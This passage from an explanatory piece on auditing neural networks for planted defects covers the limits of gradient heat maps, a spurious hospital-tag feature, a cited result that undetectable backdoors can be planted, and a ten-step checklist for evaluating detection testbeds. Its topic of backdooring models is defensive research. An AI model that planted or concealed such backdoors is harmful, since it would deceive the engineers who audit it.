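The theorem does not apply to the plain gradient for sufficiently small changes, but removing a tag is a large change. For such questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and running the network many times. The spurious score for the hospital's tag works this way. The engineer has to suspect the tag before computing the score, so a heat map can still help by suggesting what to test.

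Backdoor detection has a more general limit. As Seddik and Seddik (2026) note in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that an attacker can plant undetectable backdoors in sufficiently expressive models.

### A checklist

Someone building a testbed can work through these steps in order, and a reader can look for them in a paper that uses one.

1. Measure how strongly each network relies on its planted defect, and report this next to the tool's score.
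2. Include weak defects as well as strong ones, and several networks for each kind.
3. Give the tool only what an engineer would have. If it needs the suspect label or pictures with the trigger, say so.
4. Run the same audit without the tool, using the same pictures, networks and time.
5. Hold out normal networks from the same source as the defective ones, and report how often the tool flags them.
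6. Fix the tool's settings before testing it on defects its developer hasn't seen.
7. Repeat the scoring with a second measure, such as another image distance.
8. Ask people to name the fault in their own words, and include a group that sees no explanation.
9. Check every suggested fault by adding the feature to new pictures and removing it from others, even if nobody planted it.
10. Try the tool on an ordinary network, and report the suggestions that failed as well as those that worked.
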